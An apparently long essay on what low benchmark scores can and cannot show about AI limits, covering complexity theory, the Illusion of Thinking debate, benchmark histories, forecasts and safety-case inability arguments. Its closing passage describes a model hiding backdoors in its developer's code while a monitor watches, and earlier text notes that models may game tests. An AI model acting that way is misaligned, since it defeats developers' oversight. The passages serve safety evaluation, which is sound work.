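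Both methods make the supposed failure hard to check. Gutfreund and colleagues note that we may be unable to confirm that a formula from their procedure is satisfiable, so we may not know whether *B* was wrong about it. They wanted a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs both a formula on which the algorithm fails and a solution that proves the failure. Vereshchagin reports that later researchers built one for algorithms that search for solutions, under essentially the same assumption about SAT. This would be useful to benchmark builders, since an item with a checkable solution can't be unsolvable.

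The claim that each algorithm has some distribution that is hard for it is much weaker than the claim that a single distribution is hard for every algorithm. Cryptography needs the stronger claim, because whoever designs a code must choose its keys before knowing which algorithm will attack it. Gutfreund and colleagues construct a single distribution that is hard for every efficient algorithm, but generating it takes slightly longer than counts as efficient, and the guaranteed error rate is low.

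Each item is the output of a program picked at random from a list. For any given algorithm, a long enough list will include a program that produces items that are hard for it. If the list has 30 programs and one of them makes an algorithm err 3% of the time, the guaranteed error rate on the whole mixture is only 0.1%. The list has to keep growing to cover all possible algorithms, so this rate keeps falling as the formulas get longer.

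### Do these theorems apply to benchmarks?

*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) applies a related idea from complexity theory to the testing of language models. A coin toss is random enough for someone who only watches it, but not for someone who can use sensors and a fast computer to predict how the coin will land. The paper argues that, similarly, a claim that a model has some capability is meaningful only relative to an evaluator with stated resources.

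Murty and colleagues define a capability as a source of questions with acceptable answers. An evaluator asks a model a series of questions, then accepts or rejects the model. The model passes if the evaluator is almost as likely to accept it as to accept the real capability. Murty and colleagues want developers who spend more on models to spend more on evaluators too, so that a pass remains meaningful.

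Murty and colleagues are mainly concerned with claims of success, but their definitions also show how little a rejection can mean. In adversarial evaluation, as they describe it, the evaluator uses a model to filter out the questions that model answers correctly. If the same model is then tested and gives the same answers again, the evaluator will always reject it, however well it did on the original questions. They prove no theorems about how many questions an evaluator needs and leave that to future work.

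The hard-core lemma gives a precise bound for circuits, but the analogy with benchmarks fails in several ways. One is that to use the lemma, we would have to know that every circuit of size *s* gets at least 1% of the items wrong, including circuits that nobody has built. Testing ten models, or a thousand, would not establish this. Simple counting proves it for most functions, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but proving it for a particular function that anyone cares about is usually far beyond current methods. Even Blanc and colleagues had to use a function that they could prove exists but couldn't write down.

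The lemma also doesn't identify the hard items. The minimax theorem guarantees that the item player has a good strategy, but finding it could require comparing an astronomical number of items and circuits. The Gutfreund procedure is more practical, but it applies only to SAT-like problems, and it guarantees errors at infinitely many lengths without specifying which ones.

Even if somebody found a hard-core set, a short list of items from it would not be hard for every system, because a circuit can store the answers. For 2,500 yes-or-no items of 100 bits each, about 250,000 gates are enough to recognise every item whose answer is yes, and so to score 100%. Today's leading models are large enough to store the answers to any ordinary benchmark. A universally hard test would therefore need either a list too long for the systems to memorise or a supply of new items.

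Another difference is how low the scores are. On a hard-core set of yes-or-no items, small circuits score close to 50%, not zero. A circuit that scored zero could reverse its answer with one extra gate and score 100%, so the set would not be hard for circuits of that size. A score far below chance is a sign that someone selected the items against that system. BERT scored zero on ANLI questions with three possible labels. A system that ran BERT and then picked at random between the two labels BERT had rejected would get about half of those questions right, compared with a third for guessing. This check doesn't work for open-ended questions, where chance is already close to zero.

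An AI system's size, unlike a circuit's, also depends on how the system is used. When a model reasons for longer, makes several attempts or runs a program, it performs more computation, and the equivalent circuit gets larger. A harness that takes a majority vote over 265 attempts is much like the large circuit in Nisan's proof. So a set that was hard for every system of the model's original size might be easy for the same model with more computation or better tools.

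Finally, the lemma allows systems to do very well on items outside the hard-core set. If *δ* is 1% and *H* contains 2% of all items, a small circuit could guess on every item in *H*, get everything else right, and be 99% accurate overall. It would score about 50% on *H*, and nobody could tell from that score whether its accuracy on the other 98% was 50% or 100%.

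## Do proofs that a problem is intractable limit a model on real test items?

The hard-core lemma assumes that every circuit of a given size makes many errors, which nobody can prove for most problems of practical interest. Textbook results about intractable problems are more familiar, but they don't by themselves show that a model that fails test items from such a problem has reached a limit no better model could pass. "Intractable" describes a problem with infinitely many cases, and a test contains only a few of them.

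### Worst-case hardness

SAT is again the standard example. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. SAT is also NP-complete, which means an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

If SAT is as hard as most researchers believe, every efficient algorithm fails on some formulas, and longer formulas keep producing new failures. This worst-case hardness describes how fast the work grows with the length of the input. It doesn't determine how long any particular formula takes. Trying every combination of true and false takes about a million checks for 20 variables, which a laptop can do in moments, but about 10³⁰ checks for 100 variables.

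Worst-case hardness does not limit how well a model can do on a fixed, finite set of test items, because a program or circuit can store the answers.

SAT's intractability does not by itself limit a model on new test items, even though the model has no stored answers to them. Such a limit would have to hold for the items a tester is likely to generate, and an algorithm could solve all but one in a billion of those even if SAT is intractable.

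### Hard problems whose hard cases are rare

Impagliazzo illustrated this gap in 1995 with a story that Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) retell in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*. Professor Grouse asks his class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss, the future mathematician, succeeds, and Grouse becomes obsessed with finding a problem that Gauss can't solve.

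Whether Grouse can succeed depends on unsolved questions about computation, so Impagliazzo described five possible worlds. Nobody has proved that we don't live in the one he called Heuristica, where problems that would defeat Gauss exist but Grouse has no efficient way to generate them. *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness* (Hubáček, Naor and Yogev, 2016) describes Heuristica as a world where NP is hard in the worst case but "one simply does not encounter hard problems".

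Anyone who builds a hard test has Grouse's problem and needs average-case hardness, which always depends on a sampler, the procedure that generates the items. Roughly, a problem is hard on average for a given sampler if every efficient algorithm gets at least some fixed share *δ* of the items wrong, at infinitely many input lengths. The claim that SAT is hard on average is therefore incomplete without a method for picking the formulas.

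Grouse also has to know that his problems have solutions. Otherwise, when Gauss fails, nobody can tell whether the problem was hard or impossible, as with the broken items in real benchmarks. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove that if some problem in NP is hard on average (in a slightly stronger sense), then some sampler produces only solvable items, yet no efficient algorithm reliably finds their solutions.

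The simplest way to guarantee that a test item has a solution is to generate the two together, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. A major open question in cryptography is whether average-case hardness in NP always makes it possible to generate hard items together with their solutions.

### Random formulas near the threshold

Random 3-SAT is the best-studied sampler for SAT. Each formula consists of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and a solution must make every clause true. The sampler randomly selects the three variables in each clause and which of them to negate.

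The difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. When the ratio is low, there are many solutions and it is easy to find one, and when it is high, contradictions are usually easy to find. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), which uses these formulas to test language models, reports that the chance that a formula has a solution drops sharply around a ratio of 4.267. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), which takes the same approach, places the hard formulas around this threshold and the easy ones on either side.

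The algorithms of the 1990s could not solve large formulas just below the threshold. In 2002, the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a new algorithm, survey propagation. Their analysis suggested that the solutions to these formulas form many separate clusters, so a program that changes a few variables at a time gets stuck. Survey propagation estimates how often each variable must be true, or must be false, across the clusters. It fixes the variables with the strongest tendency, simplifies the formula and repeats. An ordinary search program can then solve what remains. This method solved formulas with as many as a million variables very close to the threshold.

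The older methods were also better than people had thought. In 2005, Sakari Seitz, Mikko Alava and Pekka Orponen reported that several local search algorithms, including WalkSAT, worked efficiently at ratios above 4.2 with the right settings. Some of the earlier failures were therefore due to poor elicitation, though of an algorithm rather than a language model.

This is consistent with the belief that SAT is intractable, because both kinds of algorithm can fail on other formulas and neither can prove that a formula has no solution. But if someone in 2001 had filled a test with large formulas at a ratio of 4.2 and predicted from NP-completeness that future programs would fail it, they would soon have been wrong.

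### Language models with and without code

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on SAT and eight other puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. The models had to write out their solutions, which a program checked. On SAT, all six models solved the two easiest levels and most failed from the third level on, but GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to the sixth. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at level 6, which the researchers had described as beyond feasible reasoning depth.

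The levels are coarse, so these results provide little evidence about where GPT-5 Pro would start to fail. But they show that NP-completeness doesn't explain why the other models failed at level 3, since GPT-5 Pro solved the same kind of formula at much higher levels.

A model that can run code doesn't have to search for a solution itself, because it can pass the formula to an existing SAT solver. The limit then depends on the solver and the formula.

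*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures how much using code can help a model. A simple program can solve the paper's task in polynomial time, and the task isn't NP-complete. A hidden rule combines many small terms, each depending on a few bits. The model receives all the terms up to some depth, along with 32 examples, and must identify the next term from 220 possibilities. At depth 255, this means working out roughly 4,000 small results and combining them without a mistake.

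| Model | Depth 15 | Depth 127 | Depth 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without code | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without code | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Running the code mattered more than writing it. In a further experiment, two smaller models could see a program that had worked on the previous step but could no longer run it, and their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

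A problem's complexity class is a poor guide to whether a model will solve items of the size used in tests. Without code, models can fail almost completely on a tractable problem, and GPT-5 Pro can solve instances of a problem that is probably intractable.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some theorems are specifically about language models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. They read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each pass through the layers produces one new token.

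William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰ if the model's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate may read any number of bits and may take a majority vote of them.

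Finding the final order of five cups from a list of shuffles is probably outside TC⁰. If a fixed number of layers were enough for lists of any length, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, a class that contains it. Most researchers doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has disproved it.

This limit also concerns what happens as the list of shuffles grows. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results the same way, and so on. A thousand shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20, so a model with dozens of layers might have enough depth for any list that fits in a test. If the two classes do differ, the theorem implies only that any fixed number of layers will eventually be too few.

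Proofs of intractability don't explain every failure on short items. Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, so if a model can't multiply twelve-digit numbers in one pass, the reason must be something else, such as its size or training.

A model that writes out intermediate steps can read them in later passes, so its number of layers no longer limits the length of the calculation. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those with polynomial-time algorithms, if the number of steps can grow as a power of the input's length. They proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. If P and NP differ, neither such a transformer nor an ordinary computer can solve every SAT formula efficiently.

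The theorem that applies depends on how the test is run. If a test requires an immediate one-letter answer, the model gets one pass, so the TC⁰ result applies. Tests of reasoning models such as o1 allow intermediate steps, and Epoch's tests on the Erdős conjectures also provide tools. Even a model without a reasoning mode gets many passes if it writes out a long solution, because it can read what it has already written.

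### The Illusion of Thinking

The puzzles that Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used in *The Illusion of Thinking* require long solutions of this kind. The researchers, who were at Apple, wanted to see how reasoning models cope as a puzzle grows while its rules stay the same. They used four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
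- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of *n* blocks into a given order.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For each puzzle size, the researchers collected 25 answers per model, usually with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, they mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs need only 11 crossings.

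Two other results seemed to point to a deeper problem. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got larger, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

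Complexity theory doesn't predict these barriers. Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for choosing each move, and the River Crossing puzzles were tiny. Shojaee and colleagues also note that models could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, which has far fewer possible solutions to search. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in training data.

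### The replies and the reruns

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to Claude Opus. His clearest point was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so models got zeros for failing to solve impossible puzzles. He also argued that models cut long answers short. When he asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they almost always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

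In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but pointed out that most of the failures had begun at three. They also replied that running out of space can't explain the early errors in Tower of Hanoi. With ten disks, the full solution takes about 1,000 moves, but the first wrong move typically came within the first 100. They rejected the test that asked models for a program because standard solutions probably appear in the training data, and because they wanted to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

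Lawsen's test shows that the models can produce the right method, but the original test shows that they can't reliably carry it out move by move. His result refutes a claim that the 15-disk puzzle is beyond these models under any conditions, but not the claim that they fail to list the moves.

Later experiments showed that the length of the answer did not fully explain the collapse. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the result, but this didn't delay the collapse either.

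In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but they follow a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work, so larger puzzles aren't always harder. It easily solved the puzzles with a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that the earlier models had mostly failed. Those failures therefore didn't show a limit on reasoning models in general.

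### Does a sudden collapse show a lack of reasoning?

A small, constant error rate can produce a sudden collapse, but Utsho and colleagues treat such a collapse as a sign of pattern matching because they assume that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a puzzle of *L* moves with probability *p*ᴸ. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles *L*.

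| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It tests models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that the models can't use memorised solutions. Accuracy collapses as the number of moves rises, and the results fit a model in which small random errors accumulate. Such errors would also explain why giving models the algorithm didn't help, since they were failing to carry out the method rather than to find it.

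Some of the original results fit a constant error rate less well. At a constant rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves however many disks there are, provided the puzzle is long enough. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks and failed before 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose its most probable next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it.

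If the errors are mostly independent, they can be corrected. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system splits the puzzle into single moves and chooses each one by a vote among several answers. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per move, a single run without voting would almost never finish correctly. A majority vote of five independent answers would be wrong only about once in 100 million moves, so a run that used such votes would solve the whole puzzle about 99% of the time.

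### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, and that any system people produce this way in the near future will therefore fall far short of human cognition.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and draw examples of how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program of limited size that chooses appropriate behaviour at least slightly more often than chance would. They prove that a method that could always find such a program in a reasonable time could also efficiently solve NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. If no method can solve those problems efficiently,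 as most researchers believe, then no method can always do what Dr Ingenia needs in a reasonable time. The result looks stronger because the program only has to do slightly better than chance.

Michael Guerzhoy objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof covers a different task from the one in the story that introduces it. The story is about the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works for any distribution a computer can sample efficiently, including those in which the right answer follows a pattern no efficient method could find. Human behaviour is one distribution, or a limited family of them, and may be much easier to learn.

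This objection seems decisive against the conclusion about AI. The same proof would apply to a program that learns to read handwritten digits, if "handwritten digits" could mean any distribution of images and labels, yet programs learned to read real digits decades ago. To repair the argument, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove that its distribution is hard to learn, and account for the possibility that a particular learning method favours the patterns that occur in human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable. The theorem does rule out, under its assumptions, a single efficient method that learns every learnable pattern.

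### What would give a real ceiling?

A theorem of this kind limits what a stated class of computation can do with stated resources as inputs grow. To apply that limit to a particular test item, we also need to know the input size at which those resources become insufficient, and the theorems about SAT and TC⁰ don't provide it.

Simple counting sometimes reveals a limit on what models can do on real test items. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so listing the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. No model, however capable, can list the 13-disk solution in that format within 64,000 tokens. But this limit applies only to writing out the moves, since a program that prints them fits easily within 64,000 tokens.

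Cryptography provides harder items. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit product of two primes, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Factoring a 617-digit product, the size that many websites have used for security, is far beyond any known method on ordinary computers. A test builder could generate thousands of these products with known answers and check responses instantly. Every current model would almost certainly score zero, with or without code. That prediction is based on decades of failed attempts to find a faster method, not on a proof that none exists. A score of zero would also be very weak evidence about the models' mathematical ability, because the best mathematicians with the best computers would score zero too.

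## Does failure by today's models say what later models will fail at?

Nobody expects next year's models to factor 617-digit products, because researchers have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one. Few hard benchmarks have such a long record of failed attempts. Most have scores only from a handful of models of about the same age, yet people often treat those scores as a forecast of what later models will fail at.

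A bound is a claim that a model testers have examined could not exceed some success rate on a set of items under any feasible conditions. A forecast is the same claim about a successor that nobody has built yet. If the successor scores above that rate, the forecast was wrong, but the bound on the older model may still be right.

Only a success by the same model can refute a bound on what that model can do. OpenAI produced such a success in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game with its reasoning preserved. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-6 Astra's much higher scores in September refuted forecasts about Sol's successors but were not evidence of what Sol could do.

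### How long the low scores lasted

These five hard benchmarks all began with scores below 10%:

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
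| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard tier | 0% (all 20 models tested, June 2025) | 33% (GPT-5.2, after December 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only questions | 8.5% (DeepSeek R1, early 2025) | 61.4% (September 2026) |

Some of the tests changed between the two scores. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 38% of the Tier 4 problems. The correction explains little of the rise, because even if every error had turned a correct answer into a failure, the early models would have solved only about 8% of the sound problems. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are comparable because they leave out Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. LiveCodeBench Pro regularly adds new contest problems, so its two scores come from different sets of problems.

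Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. Its two scores are about 20 months apart, and the best model still misses almost 40% of the questions. Some of those may be impossible to get right, because an estimated 30% or so of the chemistry and biology answers in the answer key are wrong.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also lasted well. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says on an Epoch podcast that it came out at the end of 2023 and that models didn't saturate it until about two years later. He points to the effort that went into it, with several experts reviewing each question and trying to answer one another's. By contrast, some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were already saturated when o1 came out.

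Scores on some newer benchmarks are still low or middling. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 Erdős conjectures in its official run. The best score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, was 53.9% in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs, the hardest tasks involve roughly 100,000 lines of code. At the time of the podcast, the best models had not completed any of these tasks in runs of up to about a billion tokens. MirrorCode's developer, Tom Adamczewski, guessed that they would complete them with more tokens. He had seen models solve many of the early tasks before the benchmark's release.

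It is hard to estimate from these cases how long a benchmark typically lasts before models do well on it. Any list of benchmarks with low scores will be mostly new ones, because models have had less time to improve on them. Stories about sudden rises in scores are also a biased sample, because people write more about a benchmark that models beat in six months than about one that they don't.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

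In the Rasch model, the score on equally difficult items depends on the gap between the model's ability and the items' difficulty. Suppose new models raise the best available ability by a steady half a unit a month, starting from 5 units below the items' difficulty. The best score starts at 0.7% and is still only 5% after four months, then climbs to 27% after eight, 73% after twelve and 95% after sixteen.

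Suppose that another set of items is 9 units above the first model. That model would probably score zero on 50 items from either set. But later models would reach 50% on the easier set after 10 months and on the harder set after 18. A forecaster who has only the two scores of zero can't tell which set is harder, and would learn more from easier tasks on which models sometimes succeed.

Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, fits this explanation. GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the pace since 2024, even though scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply during that period.

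### Forecasts and how they turned out

In 2025, every model scored zero on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, which consists of problems that more than 99.9% of human contestants fail to solve. Zheng and colleagues attributed the models' successes on other problems largely to precise coding and tool use, "not superior reasoning". They were describing the models of the time, but anyone who took this to be a permanent feature of language models would have expected later models to score zero too.

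The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts for the same tier from a panel surveyed in November and December 2025. The panel included AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025 before the Institute published these forecasts. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

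A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The reader added that when the panel made its forecasts, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. The number solved by at least one model had therefore risen from three to five, a smaller change than the rise in the best individual score from one to five.

With so few problems, solving five is consistent with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. But if GPT-5.2's true rate were 14%, it would solve five or more only about 5% of the time. The chance that some model would do this well by luck is somewhat higher, because the forecast was about the best score by any model. Even so, the 2030 forecast looks much too low.

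The panel was not pessimistic about everything. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard tier by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The panel may have put too much weight on a recent score near zero in its coding forecast.

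A different group made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters came through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
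|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Based on the few dozen forecasters who explained their reasoning, the post suggests that people relied on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. They also expected developers to be reluctant to report strong hacking skills.

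The median forecast was too high only for SWE-bench Verified. According to the post, flawed problems probably weren't the reason, because they make up only 5 to 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's later audit put their share at about 16%, enough to keep a model that failed all of them below the forecast. Different models had together solved 87% of the problems, so the flaws did not stop every model. Still, the flaws could have made the score forecast wrong even if the forecaster had judged the models' ability correctly.

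Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, its builder, ARC Prize, expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could solve. But with the second harness, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the typical person. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

### Old failures and new models

Bowman, who criticised test sets made of one model's failures, also wrote about how long researchers go on citing old failures. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses "underclaiming" to mean making claims that make the best systems seem much less capable than they are.

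His main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension questions. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the altered test. By 2019, a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on it. Yet a paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

Bowman also randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a 2018 model. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Careful analysis takes time, so some delay is reasonable, but a reader who compares newer models' successes with older models' failures will get a distorted picture.

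Bowman argues in a footnote that failures are worse evidence than successes about the next generation of models, because developers try to reproduce what earlier models did well and fix what they did badly. Publishing a failure may therefore help get it fixed. Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

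This doesn't mean that developers will fix every failure. Bowman also criticises hype and thinks it is rational to be sceptical of impressive scores when systems so often disappoint people afterwards.

### Did the models improve, or did they train for the test?

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train their models on similar tasks. Forecasters in the Epoch survey pointed out that many companies do this for SWE-bench Verified, and the post's author agrees, adding that some employees' job is to raise the score. A higher score might then reflect practice at one kind of task, with little improvement elsewhere.

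This worry supports a forecast that later models will pass the test but still lack the broader ability its builders wanted to measure, rather than a forecast that they will fail it.

The ARC-AGI series provides some evidence for the worry. In February 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 84.6%. A month later, the best score on the new ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, although people could solve all of its games. Skill at the grid puzzles evidently didn't carry over to the games under those conditions. But the drop can't all be due to narrow training, because the games also require players to explore and find the goal, and the harness discarded reasoning that later turned out to matter a great deal.

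New questions can rule out memorised answers. LiveCodeBench Pro collects its problems during contests, before anyone has posted solutions online. This rules out memorised solutions only if the model's training text ends before the contest. GPT-5.2 was scored months after some of those contests, so it might have seen solutions in training. Even new problems don't rule out heavy practice on the same type of problem.

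Testers can also block ways of looking up the answers and check whether the gains remain. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety removed the project history, which could contain the human fix, from the files the model receives. It also blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the code. The paper warns that stronger models may find other ways to game the test.

Another check is to compare a model's results on public and private tasks, but the comparison can be ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was much shorter when METR's public tasks were excluded, but METR doubts that training on those tasks was the main reason.

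If narrow training explains models' gains, those gains should be small on tasks that developers did not target. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6%. The improvement reportedly extends to robot tasks that the model was never explicitly trained on. That would be evidence of broader ability, but outsiders can't check the training data.

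Evidence from everyday use is mixed. The forecasters in Epoch's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Customers were evidently finding uses for the models beyond benchmarks. On the other hand, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports blind votes by users of the Arena website on which answers they prefer. In late November, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1503 points in the overall ranking and the much newer Fable 5.2 scored 1502. Many ordinary questions may be too easy to distinguish the two models. In the web development ranking, Fable 5.2 came first and Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten.

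It would be useful to know how Astra does on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI reported no GDPval score for the model, according to an EconoTimes (2026) article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

A fairer test of breadth would run Astra and older models, with their weights unchanged, on tasks designed after their release, so that none of them could have trained for those tasks. If Astra kept most of its lead, narrow training would be a poor explanation for that lead. ARC Prize is considering what its next benchmark should measure, and that benchmark could serve as such a test if the older models are still available.

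## When does a failed test rule a capability out?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs evidence that the people with access to it can't use it to do some particular dangerous thing, not a forecast about its successors. Failed tests can support this narrower claim, sometimes strongly.

Translating a French novel requires reading French, so we know that someone who can't read French can't translate one, without having to test them on it. Similarly, if a model can't succeed at a target task without succeeding at some part of it, its success rate on the whole task is at most its success rate on the part. If the model fails all 60 independent attempts at the part, the 95% upper confidence limit on both success rates is about 5%, even if nobody has tested it on the whole task.

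Failure on a separate task can also rule out the target capability, if that task is easier for the model. In both cases, the test items must be solvable, and the testers must get the model to perform at least as well as its users could. The result must also be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for later improvements in how people use the model.

### The steps of an inability argument

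Safety researchers call this kind of reasoning an inability argument: a system is safe because it couldn't cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting. Developers can use it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from an AI safety research group, divides the work into four steps:

1. The developer chooses a risk metric, a measure of the harm in question.
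2. The developer builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful task or contains easier parts of it.
3. Testers elicit the best performance they can on the proxy task.
4. The developer extrapolates from that result to a limit on the risk metric.

In Redwood's example, a model writes code for its own developer and might hide backdoors in it, flaws that let an intruder in later. The risk metric is based on how many backdoors the model would insert while in use. For the proxy task, researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor looks for them. A red team, people who play the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks. The researchers then use statistics and game theory to cautiously estimate how many backdoors the model would insert in real use.

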